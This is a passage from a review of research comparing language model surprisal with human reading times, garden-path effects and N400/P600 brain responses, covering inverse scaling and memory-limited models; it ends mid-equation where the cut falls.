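A transformer can attend to every earlier word in its context window, whereas people forget. The difference is clearest in repeated text. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that surprisal no longer predicted rereading times in OneStop once the model had the first presentation of the article in its context. The main reason is probably induction heads, which copy repeated sequences. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) identified them as a core cause of models' near-perfect guesses in repeated passages, where people asked to guess the next word did much worse.

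This is strong evidence that transformers and people remember text differently. The difference is weaker as an explanation of inverse scaling, because small transformers copy too. Pythia-70M, which Gruteke Klein and colleagues used for their main analyses, was the smallest of the 30 models they compared and fitted reading times best. Perfect recall could still contribute to inverse scaling if larger models make better use of it in ordinary, unrepeated text, but results from repeated articles can't establish that they do.

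### The case that models are superhuman predictors

In their 2026 opinion article *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen bring these findings together and argue that language models now predict text much better than people do, so the models' surprisal is too low for words that readers fail to predict. Part of this advantage comes from long-term memory. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", while many readers never knew the fact or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child meets at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's open model Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, and models can memorise some passages after a few exposures. The other part comes from short-term memory. A transformer can retrieve the name of a minor character in a Russian novel thousands of words after its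 last mention.

The argument accounts for the rise and fall in fit. As a weak model improves, it gets closer to readers until it predicts about as well as they do, and with further improvement it predicts better than they do. Oh and Linzen also cite Škrjanec and Demberg (2026), who found that some extra training on biology and physics texts helped models predict the reading times of people who knew those subjects, but too much made the fit worse.

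The Pythia models predict reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, more than ten times as many as a twelve-year-old has encountered. The best fit therefore can't simply come when a model has been trained on as much language as a person has encountered. Networks may learn less from each sentence than children, who also see and handle the things people talk about.

Oh and Linzen call the evidence observational and preliminary, because the usual corpora don't vary what readers know or remember in a controlled way. They propose recording reading times for sentences about real people and places, then asking each reader which facts were familiar. On their account, readers who knew where Presley was born should read "Tupelo" quickly, much as a large model's surprisal predicts, and the others should slow down. This experiment would separate the effect of knowledge from the other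 differences between common words and names or rare words.

### Giving models a worse memory

If models remember too much, weakening their memory should improve the fit. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, tried this with a small network of two layers, trained on about two billion tokens. They used ALiBi, a method that lowers a head's attention score in proportion to distance. If $s_{ij}$ is the original score that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$, the new attention weight is proportional to

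$$e^{s_{ij}} \times e^{-m(i-j)}.$$

The four heads in each layer had decay rates $m$ of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256. For a word 16 tokens back, the extra factor is about 0.02 in the first head and 0.94 in the final one, so the first head draws on little beyond the few most recent words, while the final head draws on most of the passage.

Surprisal from a network trained with this bias throughout fitted reading times better than surprisal from the standard network. Total log-likelihood over six English corpora rose by more than 400. The gain is reliable but small, averaging about half a thousandth of a nat for each of the 731,917 observations. When Clark and colleagues added the bias only after training, the fit was worse than the standard network's, perhaps because the network had never learned to work with a fading memory.

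Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, found the opposite for reading. They trained networks of 14 million parameters on 10 or 100 million words of mostly speech and child-friendly text. In the main version, the network kept the last ten tokens perfectly, and its attention to earlier words faded along a fixed curve. For each of ten random starting points, they trained one network with fading memory and one without on identical data, so memory was the only difference within a pair.

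The fading networks predicted text slightly better. They also scored higher on BLiMP, by 1.0 percentage points after training on 10 million words and 2.3 after 100 million. BLiMP tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. But their fit to Natural Stories reading times fell by 176 log-likelihood units with the smaller training set and 98 with the larger, and their fit to Dundee fell by 17 and 18, respectively.

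Several differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results, and neither experiment isolates them. ALiBi makes some heads forget faster than others, and Clark and colleagues think this mixture matters, possibly because it lets different heads track different grammatical relations. Thamma and Heilbron imposed the same forgetting curve on every head. Clark and colleagues also trained their network on a single pass through two billion tokens of varied text, close to the amount at which surprisal fits reading times best, while Thamma and Heilbron trained theirs on about 20 or 200 passes through a much smaller collection. Finally, Clark and colleagues removed the network's usual method of encoding word positions when they trained it with ALiBi, so forgetting may not account for all of their gain.

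A humanlike memory limit during training may not consistently help a network predict reading, because it affects what the network learns as well as what it can use at a given word. In Thamma and Heilbron's networks, the limit pushed learning towards local grammar such as subject–verb agreement. The resulting probabilities were better in general but no closer to a reader's.

Thamma and Heilbron's result is also a problem for the superhuman account. Networks trained on 10 million words have no superhuman store of facts, yet better prediction still came with a poorer fit to reading times. The fit worsened mainly on infrequent words, as that account predicts, but Thamma and Heilbron did not find the underestimated reading times that should accompany memorised rare words. Something else can apparently make the fit worsen as prediction improves, at least in small networks.

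### Do readers rely on short word sequences?

Michaelov and Levy propose instead that reading times in ordinary text mostly reflect n-gram statistics, the frequencies of single words and short word sequences. Networks learn these statistics early in training. The more complex patterns they learn later improve prediction but have little to do with how long readers look at a word.

To test this, they took Pythia models at many points in training and measured how well each model's surprisal correlated with n-gram surprisal and with reading times in the Provo corpus. The two correlations rose and fell together. They repeated the analysis with two more model families and with the GECO corpus. For gaze duration and word pairs, the correlation between the two series was between 0.967 and 0.993 in all six combinations of model family and corpus. These figures are high, but anything else that rose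 and fell on the same schedule during training would produce similar ones. The surprisal of the best neural models also correlated slightly better with reading times than n-gram surprisal did.

Michaelov and Levy use timing to support the hypothesis. The eyes usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain needs more than 100 milliseconds to prepare the next movement, so it must start preparing to leave a word at most about 450 milliseconds after the eyes first reach the previous word. By then the reader has recognised the previous word but may not have worked it into the meaning of the sentence, so any prediction that affects eye movements may have to rely on shallow information.

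Brain imaging makes the timing argument less convincing as a full explanation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen over several seconds, so what it records isn't limited by when the eyes must move on. Lin and Schuler (2026), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested 17 models from three families on two fMRI datasets and found inverse scaling in both. Earlier tests with fewer models had shown no clear trend. The pattern doesn't hold for every brain measure, since Michaelov and Bergen (2026) report that better language models predict the N400 better.

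### Contrary evidence

Nearly all of this work uses English. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five sizes of Pythia-style models on 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested 40 saved copies of each on three eye-tracking corpora. On news reports and encyclopedia texts they found inverse scaling. On a translated detective novel the largest models did best. For total reading time, the fit gain on the novel rose from 1,216 in the smallest model to 2,642 in the largest, while on the encyclopedia texts it fell from 100 to 28. (The gains depend on the number of observations, so only comparisons within a corpus mean anything.)

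The results on the novel are also evidence against a simple n-gram account. During training, the largest Chinese model's surprisal moved away from three-word statistics by the same amount on the novel and on the news reports. Yet its fit fell from its peak by at most 3 per cent on the novel, compared with 24 to 41 per cent on the news, depending on the reading measure. Becoming less like an n-gram model is therefore not enough to cause a large drop in fit. Zhu and colleagues mention genre as a possible reason for the difference, though they have only one work of fiction. Genre alone seems unlikely to explain it, because Oh and colleagues found inverse scaling in the English GECO data, which also come from a detective novel.

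People's own predictions also challenge the idea that larger models simply move away from human expectations. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 sentence beginnings, each with at least 100 human completions, and compared the ranking of those completions with the ranking in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models generally agreed with people better. They also resembled n-grams less, as their correlation with five-word statistics fell from 0.57 in Pythia-70M to 0.44 in Pythia-2.8B.

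The agreement is still not close. The largest model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of the participants supplied. Completing a sentence also differs from reading it. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found that surprisal from GPT-2 small predicted reading times better than human completion probabilities did on four of six datasets. To find out why, they degraded GPT-2's probabilities in several ways. In one test, they estimated the probabilities from only as many sampled words as there were human answers, which made them as coarse as the human ones. They conclude that GPT-2's advantage comes partly from the finer resolution of its probabilities, and partly from distinguishing words of similar meaning and estimating the probabilities of rare words.

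These results suggest how both findings can be true. Completions mostly reveal the few words that come to mind first, and larger models rank those words more as people do. But a reading corpus includes every word of the text, and larger models can become far better than people at predicting the many words that hardly anyone would have supplied. Jacobs and Grobol add that completing a sentence may draw more on meaning and distant context than reading does, in which case Michaelov and Levy's hypothesis could also be right.

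### Which models researchers have tested

| Study | Models | Parameters | Human data | Fit as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Schuler, 17 models | GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT | 124 million to 66 billion | English reading times, two corpora | worse |
| Oh and Schuler, training copies | Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | English reading times, two corpora | worse after full training |
| Oh and colleagues | Pythia-style, without leakage | 28 to 162 million | English reading times, five corpora | worse |
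| Gruteke Klein and colleagues | 30 models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma | 70 million to 70 billion | English eye tracking, OneStop | worse overall |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pythia-style, Chinese | 14 million to 1.4 billion | Chinese eye tracking, three corpora | better in one, worse in two |
| Jacobs and Grobol | Pythia | 14 million to 2.8 billion | English sentence completions | better |

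Most of the models tested are open models from 2019 to 2024, trained only to predict the next token. Researchers have mostly not tested current frontier systems. Calculating surprisal requires the probability a model assigns to each word of a text someone else wrote, and commercial services often don't disclose it. Today's assistants also undergo further training, including reinforcement learning that rewards useful responses, which can change these probabilities considerably. Jacobs and Grobol warn that their results may not apply to such systems. It is reasonable to guess that the trend continues in frontier models, but nobody has measured it.

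### Outputs and internals

In most of the English data, once a model passes a fairly modest level of skill at predicting text, further improvement moves its output probabilities away from readers' expectations. This pattern is called inverse scaling. Surprisal from large models still predicts reading times better than word length and the other baseline measures alone.

The poorer fit of larger models does not imply that they process text less like people do, because they could differ from readers mainly in what they know. An astronomer reading a popular article about the Sun, for example, easily reads technical names that slow other readers down. The astronomer's expectations would predict the average reader's times badly, but this would not be evidence that the astronomer's brain processes sentences differently. The earlier stages of a large model may also produce more humanlike predictions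 than its final probabilities, as Kuribayashi and colleagues argue from the inner layers of such models. Nor does a good fit show that a small model processes text as people do, since counts of words and word pairs correlate with reading times almost as well.

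## Garden-path sentences and the limits of prediction

The comparisons so far average over ordinary text, which contains too few misleading sentences to show whether a theory fails on them. Researchers therefore also test surprisal on garden-path sentences, like the one about the hiker and the dog, where they know in advance which word should cause difficulty.

### Three constructions and two explanations

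Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, wrote sentences in sets of three that share the word at which readers discover their mistake. Here that word is "remained", and adding the material in brackets gives the control sentence, which doesn't mislead anyone:

- The girl found (that) the lamb remained relatively calm.
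- When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained relatively calm.
- The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained relatively calm.

The "found" sentence (which psycholinguists label NP/S) works like the hiker example. In the "attacked" sentence (NP/Z), readers take the lamb to be the victim, but it is the subject of the main clause. In the "fed" sentence (MV/RR), they assume that the girl was feeding a lamb, but somebody was serving lamb to her. This last type has the same structure as Hale's sentence about the horse, and people find it the hardest of the three. The garden-path effect is the extra time that people spend on "remained", or on the word after it, compared with the same word in the control sentence.

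Surprisal theory explains the effect as it does any other slowdown, because "remained" forces readers to shift much of their belief to a structure they had thought improbable. In older, two-stage theories, readers keep only one structure or a few, and when none fits the next word they have to go back and build another, which psycholinguists call reanalysis. Surprisal theory is simpler, and it also predicts the size of the effect, which researchers can check against reading times measured in milliseconds.

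### From ordinary sentences to misleading ones

Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, tested whether surprisal accounts for the size of the garden-path slowdown. People read garden-path sentences mixed with ordinary ones, called fillers. The researchers fit a regression to the fillers alone to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, after allowing for word length, frequency and position. They multiplied this rate by the difference in surprisal between the garden-path sentence and its control, then compared the result with the human slowdown. If surprisal theory is right, a bit should add the same reading time in garden-path sentences as in fillers.

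Even before anyone ran a model, predictability seemed unlikely to explain the size of the garden-path effect. An earlier experiment had found an effect of 70 milliseconds for the "attacked" type, and Smith and Levy had estimated that each bit of surprisal adds about 4 milliseconds in self-paced reading. To produce that effect, the critical word would need 70/4 = 17.5 more bits in the misleading sentence than in the control, which would make it about 185,000 times less probable.

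Van Schijndel and Linzen ran the test with recurrent networks, which predicted a slowdown for all three constructions but underestimated its size. The networks also predicted a larger slowdown for the "found" type than for the "attacked" type, whereas people slowed down by 15 milliseconds on the "found" type and 28 on the "attacked" type.

People may give more weight to structure than a network trained to predict words does. A word can be improbable because it is rare, like "microbes" after "the newfound", or because it introduces an unexpected structure, like "trying" in "girls trying to save up", and ordinary surprisal combines the two. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) trained networks to predict both the next word and its grammatical category, using detailed categories that encode how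 a word combines with its neighbours. This gave them a separate measure of structural surprisal, which the regression could weight independently. The predicted garden-path effects grew but were still at most about a tenth the size of the human ones.

Huang and colleagues then collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people, with at least 220 readers for every sentence. At the word after "remained", people slowed down by 202 milliseconds in the "fed" type, 150 in the "attacked" type and 64 in the "found" type. GPT-2 small predicted a slowdown of 7 milliseconds for the "fed" type, and its predictions for the three constructions were too close together to rank. The human slowdowns are several times larger than those van Schijndel and Linzen worked with. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because each person saw only four sentences of a kind and had little chance to get used to them.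 The size of a garden-path effect evidently depends a good deal on the experiment, but surprisal underestimated it in both studies.

### Moving on and looking back

The 2026 eye-tracking study by Timkey and colleagues used the sentences from the 2,000-person experiment but showed each one in full, so that readers could look back. It also used 40 sentences from the Provo corpus as fillers. The researchers compared the eye movements of 368 readers with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from transformers of many sizes and stages of training, recurrent networks, networks that build explicit grammatical structures, and models designed to forget some of their context.

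The table compares the average garden-path effect across the three constructions with the closest prediction from any family of models. The go-past times include only trials in which the reader's first visit to the word ended with a backward jump, so they are much longer than ordinary go-past averages.

| Measure | Word | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving on | disambiguating | +17 ms | +12 ms |
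| | next | +16 ms | +12 ms |
| Rate of backward jumps | disambiguating | +92% | +8% |
| | next | +102% | +21% |
| Go-past time after a backward jump | disambiguating | +313 ms | +29 ms |
| | next | +584 ms | +29 ms |

When readers carried on past the critical word, surprisal roughly predicted the delay. It did not predict how often they would turn back or how long they would then spend rereading. Even the time on the word just before a backward jump rose by 51 milliseconds, while the predicted rise was 6. Results were similar for object relative clauses such as "the bus driver who the kids followed". The forward delay at the second "the" was 17 milliseconds, close to the predicted 14, but backward jumps from "kids" rose by 154 per cent, far more than the predicted 24 per cent.

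The agreement in forward reading is weaker than it looks. The interval around the 17 milliseconds is wide enough to include a true effect twice the size of the prediction. GPT-2 also clearly underpredicted the slowdown at the word after the disambiguating one in the "fed" type, which was 33 milliseconds rather than the predicted 11. That error is still small compared with the errors for rereading.

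Could a poor estimate of the rate explain the rereading result? Timkey and colleagues checked by making every assumption as generous as they could. The steepest plausible rate for go-past time, from any model, was 12.4 milliseconds per bit. The highest surprisal which that model gave to any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits, a probability of about 1 in 34 million. Suppose that the critical word had all 25 bits in the misleading sentence and was perfectly predictable in the control. The predicted effect would be

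$$25 \text{ bits} \times 12.4 \text{ ms per bit} = 310 \text{ ms},$$

which is still below 419 milliseconds, the lower bound they use for the human effect at the next word. Reaching even that bound would take about 34 bits, or odds of 1 in 17 billion. (They give the bound as 441 milliseconds when they report the effect itself, which would take nearly 36 bits.)

All of this assumes that reading time rises in a straight line with surprisal, but very surprising words might slow readers by much more than a straight line predicts. The researchers therefore compared words with similar surprisal. Among words with a GPT-2 surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, go-past time at the following word averaged 802 milliseconds in the filler sentences and 1,840 in the garden-path sentences. Any curve that never falls as surprisal rises has to predict roughly the same time for both groups, so if it is steep enough to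 fit the garden-path sentences, it will predict far too much rereading in ordinary text. Differences in word length and frequency don't account for the gap.

Both arguments rule out explanations based on the *models'* surprisal. Readers might find "remained" far less probable than any of the models estimated, in which case reading time could in principle still increase linearly with the readers' own surprisal. Timkey and colleagues answer that if the models' estimates were so far off, they should have failed on forward reading too. This argument is good but not conclusive, because readers weren't assigned at random to move on or look back. Those who had the right structure in mind may have moved on, while those who had lost it looked back. A model would then match the first group and badly underestimate the surprise of the second.

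### Do models keep too many structures open?

The idea that some readers have lost the right structure can be tested, provided that a model keeps a countable list of structures. GPT-2 has no such list. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict the next word together with the steps for building a grammatical tree, or parse. After each word, a search procedure keeps the $k$ most probable parses and drops the others. The probability of the next word is the average over the parses that remain, weighted by their probabilities:

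$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{context})\, P(w \mid s, \text{context}).$$

A made-up example shows how dropping a parse affects surprisal. Suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb" a network assigns a probability of 15/16 to the parse in which the girl did the feeding and 1/16 to the parse in which she was fed. The next word is "remained", which has a probability of 1/4,096 under the first parse, which is wrong, and 1/64 under the second, which is right. With both parses available, "remained" has a probability of about 0.0012 and a surprisal of 9.7 bits. If memory can hold only the wrong parse, the surprisal is 12 bits. Losing the right parse therefore adds a little over 2 bits, or around 5 milliseconds at the roughly 2 milliseconds per bit that Huang and colleagues found in their filler sentences.

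The researchers trained 20 of these networks and let each keep between 1 and 1,000 parses. The predicted garden-path effects were largest when the networks kept 2 to 10, consistent with the hypothesis. They were smallest with a single parse, because that parse was often so bad that "remained" fitted the control sentence no better than the misleading one. But at every setting the predicted effects were far smaller than the slowdowns in the 2,000-person data.

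In the most extreme version, the researchers sorted the 1,000 parses by hand and kept only those with the wrong structure, to match a reader who has been completely misled. The predicted effect was still many times too small. Even with only wrong parses, the network gives "remained" a probability fairly typical of unlikely words, although the word is ungrammatical under those parses, so a different way of choosing parses couldn't fix the problem.

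The results on ordinary filler sentences also fit poorly with the idea of a fixed human limit. Surprisal fitted reading times better as the number of parses went up, with little further gain beyond about 25. If people can hold only a handful of structures at once, the same small number should work best for both kinds of sentence.

### Are the models' probabilities wrong?

The remaining defence is that people treat "remained" as close to impossible and networks do not. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, tried to build a network that does. They trained GPT-2 further on the garden-path data from Huang and colleagues to bring the reading times predicted from its surprisal closer to the real ones. They used a penalty to discourage the training from improving the fit by changing the number of milliseconds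 per bit. The test sentences had different ambiguous verbs and critical words from the training sentences.

Before this training, surprisal from GPT-2 small accounted for 7 per cent of the human slowdown in the "fed" type, 19 per cent in the "found" type and 15 per cent in the "attacked" type. Afterwards it accounted for 73, 83 and 73 per cent, and it predicted the right order of difficulty for the three constructions. Training on the "fed" type alone raised the predicted effect for the "found" type from about 10 to 52 milliseconds, so the network had learned something more general than which verbs cause difficulty. Its fit to three corpora of ordinary reading also improved. But it predicted text less well, with perplexity on Natural Stories rising from 53 to 80, and its score on the BLiMP grammar test fell by about two percentage points.

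This refutes the claim that no network could do it. But the trained network's surprisal may no longer measure expectation, because the network learned from human reading times. If part of the human delay comes from reanalysis, training would have built that part into the word probabilities. The size of the delay makes this explanation hard to dismiss. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a slowdown of 202 milliseconds corresponds to about 100 bits, or odds of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Readers come across misprints and missing commas far more often than that, so it is difficult to see how a sensible reader could be so sure that "remained" wasn't coming.

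Yoshida and colleagues checked whether their method could imitate any reading difficulty, whatever its cause. They repeated it on object relative clauses, where many psycholinguists blame memory for the slow reading of the verb. The best network captured only 22 per cent of the effect, and in most cases the fit to ordinary text got worse. That is somewhat reassuring, though the results aren't fully comparable because this version left out the surprisal of preceding words. They also worry about what their success means for surprisal theory, which requires only that *some* set of probabilities predict reading times. If researchers may train a network in any way they like, they can perhaps always find such a set. They suggest limiting the training, for instance to the amount of text a person could meet, or asking for evidence that the brain holds the competing structures.

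For now, the view that improbability is only one cause of rereading looks stronger. It explains both the difference between moving on and looking back and the failure of the networks that had only the wrong parse. The trained GPT-2 is a counterexample to the broader argument based on failed models, but Yoshida and colleagues tested it only on self-paced reading. Nobody has yet shown that the model's probabilities predict when people look back, or that they match what people expect when asked to continue the sentences.

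### Is the model's processing unlike ours?

If the models' probabilities are wrong, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability than people do to a sentence abandoning its most likely structure. This difference is in the model's outputs and may be fairly superficial, since training on about 1,600 words at a time removed most of it. Yoshida and colleagues did not examine what that training changed inside the network.

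If rereading has a separate cause, the models' expectations could be close to a reader's, and the two would differ in what happens after the surprise. But surprisal at "remained" can't show whether a model does anything like reanalysis, because the model calculates the word's probability from "The girl fed the lamb", before processing "remained". Any revision would happen in the hidden states at "remained" and later words, and could affect only the probabilities of the words after "remained".

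The gap between 584 and 29 milliseconds is therefore poor evidence that transformers fail to recover from a garden path. A transformer can't revise its vectors for "fed" and "lamb", but it can use them again at later positions and arrive at the right structure there. To find out whether it does this, or whether it represented both structures from the start, researchers have to look at its internal features.

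People often don't recover from misleading sentences. Huang and colleagues asked participants questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" after these sentences. Participants answered correctly only 44 per cent of the time for the "fed" type and 37 per cent for the "attacked" type. A model that kept interpreting the sentence to mean that the girl had fed the lamb would be making a mistake that people often make.

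## Brain potentials: the N400 and the P600

Yoshida and colleagues worried that researchers who are free to train a network however they like can always find word probabilities that fit reading times. Brain recordings make this harder because they give two responses to the same word, which don't always change together. The N400 responds mainly to how well a word's meaning connects with the context, and the later P600 mainly to whether the word makes the sentence ungrammatical or implausible.

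Delogu and colleagues (2019) separated the N400 and the P600 in an experiment that Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*. Twenty-six people read short German stories like the ones below, all ending with the same sentence about a menu. The table compares the response to "menu" in each story with the response in the first story.

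| Story before "Before long, he opened the menu" | N400 | P600 |
|---|---|---|
| John entered the restaurant. | baseline | baseline |
| John left the restaurant. | no clear change | larger |
| John entered the apartment. | larger | larger, after a correction |

Readers associate menus with restaurants whether John is arriving or leaving, and this association seems to keep the N400 small in both cases. But people rarely open a menu after leaving a restaurant, and the P600 is larger when John does so.

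Surprisal gives each word a single number, $S$. Suppose the N400 has size $f(S)$ and the P600 has size $g(S)$, and both increase with $S$. If the N400 is the same in the two restaurant stories, $S$ must be the same too, so the P600 can't differ. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns and however it was trained.

The argument holds only if the two N400s are equal, and a study of 26 people could miss a small difference. However, Krieger and colleagues cite several other studies that found no larger N400 in implausible sentences, most notably sentences that reverse who does what to whom.

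### How closely surprisal tracks the N400

Surprisal predicts the N400 well in most sentences, where an unexpected word is also unrelated to its context. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021), in *So Cloze yet so Far*, compared surprisal from eight language models with people's predictions, using recordings from 334 people at nine British laboratories. To avoid putting the human predictions at a disadvantage, they removed every noun that nobody had supplied when asked to complete the sentence. This left 15,551 recordings from 94 sentences.

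The regression with GPT-3 surprisal scored 11.4 points lower than the one with human completions on Akaike's information criterion (AIC), where lower is better and a gap of more than 4 counts as substantial. Two models that learn by filling gaps in text, RoBERTa and ALBERT, also beat the human completions, while GPT-2 and the older recurrent networks did worse. Once GPT-3 surprisal was in the regression, adding the human completions did not significantly improve the fit. Part of GPT-3's advantage may come from finer resolution, since only 30 people completed each sentence. Nair and Oh found such an advantage for reading times.

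In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) tested whether surprisal could also replace other explanations of the N400. Fifty people read 125 sentence beginnings with four kinds of ending. For example, "It's hard to admit when one is" ended with "wrong", "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened". In a separate survey, about half of the people, on average, supplied endings like "wrong", but only 2.3 per cent supplied those like "incorrect" or "lonely". Raters found all three of these kinds plausible, but found endings like "screened" implausible.

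The researchers used a likelihood-ratio statistic, where higher is better, to measure how much each predictor improved the fit to the N400. The statistic was 127 for GPT-3 surprisal, 115 for plausibility ratings, 32 for human completions, and 49 and 31 for two measures of how close the ending's meaning was to the rest of the sentence. Once surprisal was in the regression, neither plausibility nor similarity to the context significantly improved the fit.

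The N400 for endings like "incorrect" was almost as small as for "wrong", and GPT-3's surprisal did not fully explain this. Adding a measure of how similar each ending was to the most expected one improved the fit slightly, but the improvement was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence that being related to the expected ending reduces a word's N400 by more than it reduces its surprisal.

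The relationship also seems to be curved. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* reports that, in 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, surprisal raised to the power 0.6 captured everything that either surprisal or plain probability explained. With that power, an increase in surprisal from 5 to 10 bits enlarges the N400 only about half as much as an increase from 0 to 5. A linking hypothesis that works for reading times therefore may not carry over to the N400. The menu stories are still a problem for surprisal, because the argument based on them holds for any rising curve.

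### Larger models do better here

Inverse scaling does not extend to the N400. In *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at stages of training from none to 300 billion tokens, on nine published N400 studies and four reading-time datasets. The fit to reading times peaked at two billion tokens, as Oh and Schuler had found. The fit to the N400 was poor and didn't change during the first two billion tokens. After that, it improved with more training and more parameters, and larger models gained more from the extra training.

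Michaelov and Bergen also found that, on other tests, simple next-word prediction improved most during the first two billion tokens, after which the models increasingly improved at producing text that makes sense. They suggest that reading times reflect more superficial statistics, while the N400 depends more on meaning. The timing fits this explanation, but many other abilities also develop late in training. Kuribayashi and colleagues attribute the contrast between reading times and the N400 partly to researchers' habit of taking predictions only from a model's last layer.

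Whether larger models are less humanlike depends on the human measure used. Among Pythia models, small or briefly trained ones best match reading times, while large, fully trained ones best match the N400.

### Where one number fails

Krieger and colleagues tested three German models on the menu-story experiment and two others. The models were LeoLM, with 13 billion parameters, and two versions of GerPT-2, with 876 million and 176 million. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted voltage from surprisal at each electrode and each moment. They then averaged the predicted voltages by condition to see whether the differences between conditions matched those in people.

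On the menu stories, LeoLM gave "menu" a higher surprisal when John had left the restaurant than when he had entered it. This difference is sensible, but it predicts a larger N400, which people didn't show. The smallest model barely distinguished the two restaurant stories, so it matched the human N400 result, apparently because it relied on the association between restaurants and menus. None of the three models reproduced the P600.

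In another experiment, people read sentences in which someone sharpened or ate an axe, with a clause about stacking wood or watching a film between the verb and "axe". The N400 to "axe" was larger when the verb made the word unexpected, and also when the clause was unrelated to it. The P600 depended only on the verb. The two larger models roughly reproduced the N400 pattern. But their surprisal at "axe" also rose after the unrelated clause, so they wrongly predicted a small P600 difference between the two "ate" sentences.

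The remaining experiment repeated the word "tourist" several times before someone dismissed, weighed or signed the tourist. The N400 was the same for all three verbs, while the P600 increased from "dismissed" to "weighed" and again to "signed". In the models, the surprisal of "tourist" was higher after "weighed" and "signed" than after "dismissed", but nearly the same for the two odd verbs. The models therefore predicted a larger P600 after the odd verbs but not the increase from "weighed" to "signed". The two larger models also predicted an N400 difference that did not occur.

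An ordinary correlation would have hidden most of these failures. Across the three experiments, surprisal from every model significantly improved the prediction of average voltage in both time windows, except for the smallest model in the N400 window of the tourist experiment. Surprisal from the two larger models was a significant predictor in that window, although people showed no N400 effect there.

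Larger Pythia models fit the N400 better, and LeoLM's error on the menu stories probably doesn't contradict this. When expectation and relatedness vary together, a model that predicts words better will usually predict the N400 better. The menu stories hold relatedness constant, and in them good predictions lead to the wrong N400. LeoLM also had far more training data than the other two models, so its size may not be the reason for the difference.

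Krieger and colleagues conclude that the P600 is the better measure of a word's true surprisal. They argue that a word's probability should depend on whether it can come next, and that association alone shouldn't matter. Association doesn't affect the P600, which responds to words that are unexpected because of grammar, meaning or world knowledge. The researchers expect better models to fit the P600 more closely, and LeoLM had the best overall fit in two of the three experiments.

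The evidence for this is still limited. Frank and colleagues (2015) found no relationship between surprisal and the P600, though they used older models and a fairly early time window. De Varda and colleagues (2023) found one in the same recordings using surprisal from GPT models. The P600 in the apartment story also depends on a correction. Because the N400 is a negative voltage and the P600 a positive one, a long-lasting N400 can cancel the P600 that follows. To remove this overlap, the researchers regressed the voltages on ratings of plausibility and association, then estimated the voltages with association held at its average. These corrected voltages can vary between stories only with plausibility, so testing surprisal against them comes close to testing whether surprisal resembles people's plausibility ratings.

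### A test with voices

A study of speech shows that a result for one potential can easily be mistaken for a match with human processing. Wu, Duan and Cai (2025), in *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models*, used brain recordings from 60 people listening to 80 Mandarin sentences, each spoken in both a fitting and an unfitting voice. Mismatches that broke a social stereotype, such as a man mentioning getting a manicure, produced an N400, while biologically impossible ones, such as a man saying he was pregnant, produced a P600.

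The researchers played the same recordings, cut off before the critical word, to two models that accept sound, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. Surprisal from Qwen2-Audio predicted the voltage between 300 and 600 milliseconds but not between 600 and 1,000. Surprisal from Ultravox did not reliably predict the voltage in either window. Qwen2-Audio's surprisal was about 0.4 bits higher when the voice did not fit, with no significant difference between social and biological mismatches. Similar increases in surprisal therefore accompanied an N400 for one type of mismatch and a P600 for the other.

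The difference between the two time windows is uncertain. The estimated effect of surprisal was −0.50 (standard error 0.16) in the earlier window and −0.22 (standard error 0.18) in the later one, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether they differ. The later window is also hard to interpret because social mismatches still produced a negative voltage there, while biological mismatches produced a positive one.

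Wu and colleagues suggest that people go back and reanalyse an impossible statement, while the models can't because they predict in a single pass. As with garden-path sentences, surprisal can't test this suggestion, because the model calculates it before processing the critical word.

### Splitting surprisal in two

If one number can't predict both potentials, two might. In *Decomposition of surprisal*, Li and Futrell (2024) divide a word's surprisal between a quick interpretation and the extra work needed to reach the literal one. Let $x$ be the word on the page and $w$ a word that the reader might take it to be. Before seeing $x$, the reader expects $w$ with a probability $p(w)$, which the researchers take from GPT-2's prediction in that context. After a quick look, the reader's belief in $w$ is

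$$q(w) = \frac{p(w)\, e^{-\lambda d(w,x)}}{Z},$$

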